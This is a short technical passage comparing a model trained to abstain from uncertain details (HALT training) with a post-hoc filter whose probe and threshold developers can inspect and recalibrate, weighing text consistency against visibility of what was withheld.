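Trained abstention also helps keep longer text consistent, an advantage that does not arise in short answers. A model that leaves out the name of a prize as it writes is less likely to mention "the prize" two sentences later, whereas a filter that removes the name afterward may leave that reference behind. However, nobody can see what the trained model withheld. Filtering preserves the full draft, so a developer can count the correct names that were removed, lower the threshold, or show a specialist a dose that the filter removed.

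A developer can put a filter on top of a trained model, but the filter can only remove more details. If HALT training has taught the model to leave out birth dates that it would get right four times in five, the filter can't restore them at any threshold. A developer who needs several levels of caution from one system would do better to train the model for accuracy and leave the withholding to the filter, refitting the filter's probe and recalibrating its threshold after every round of training.
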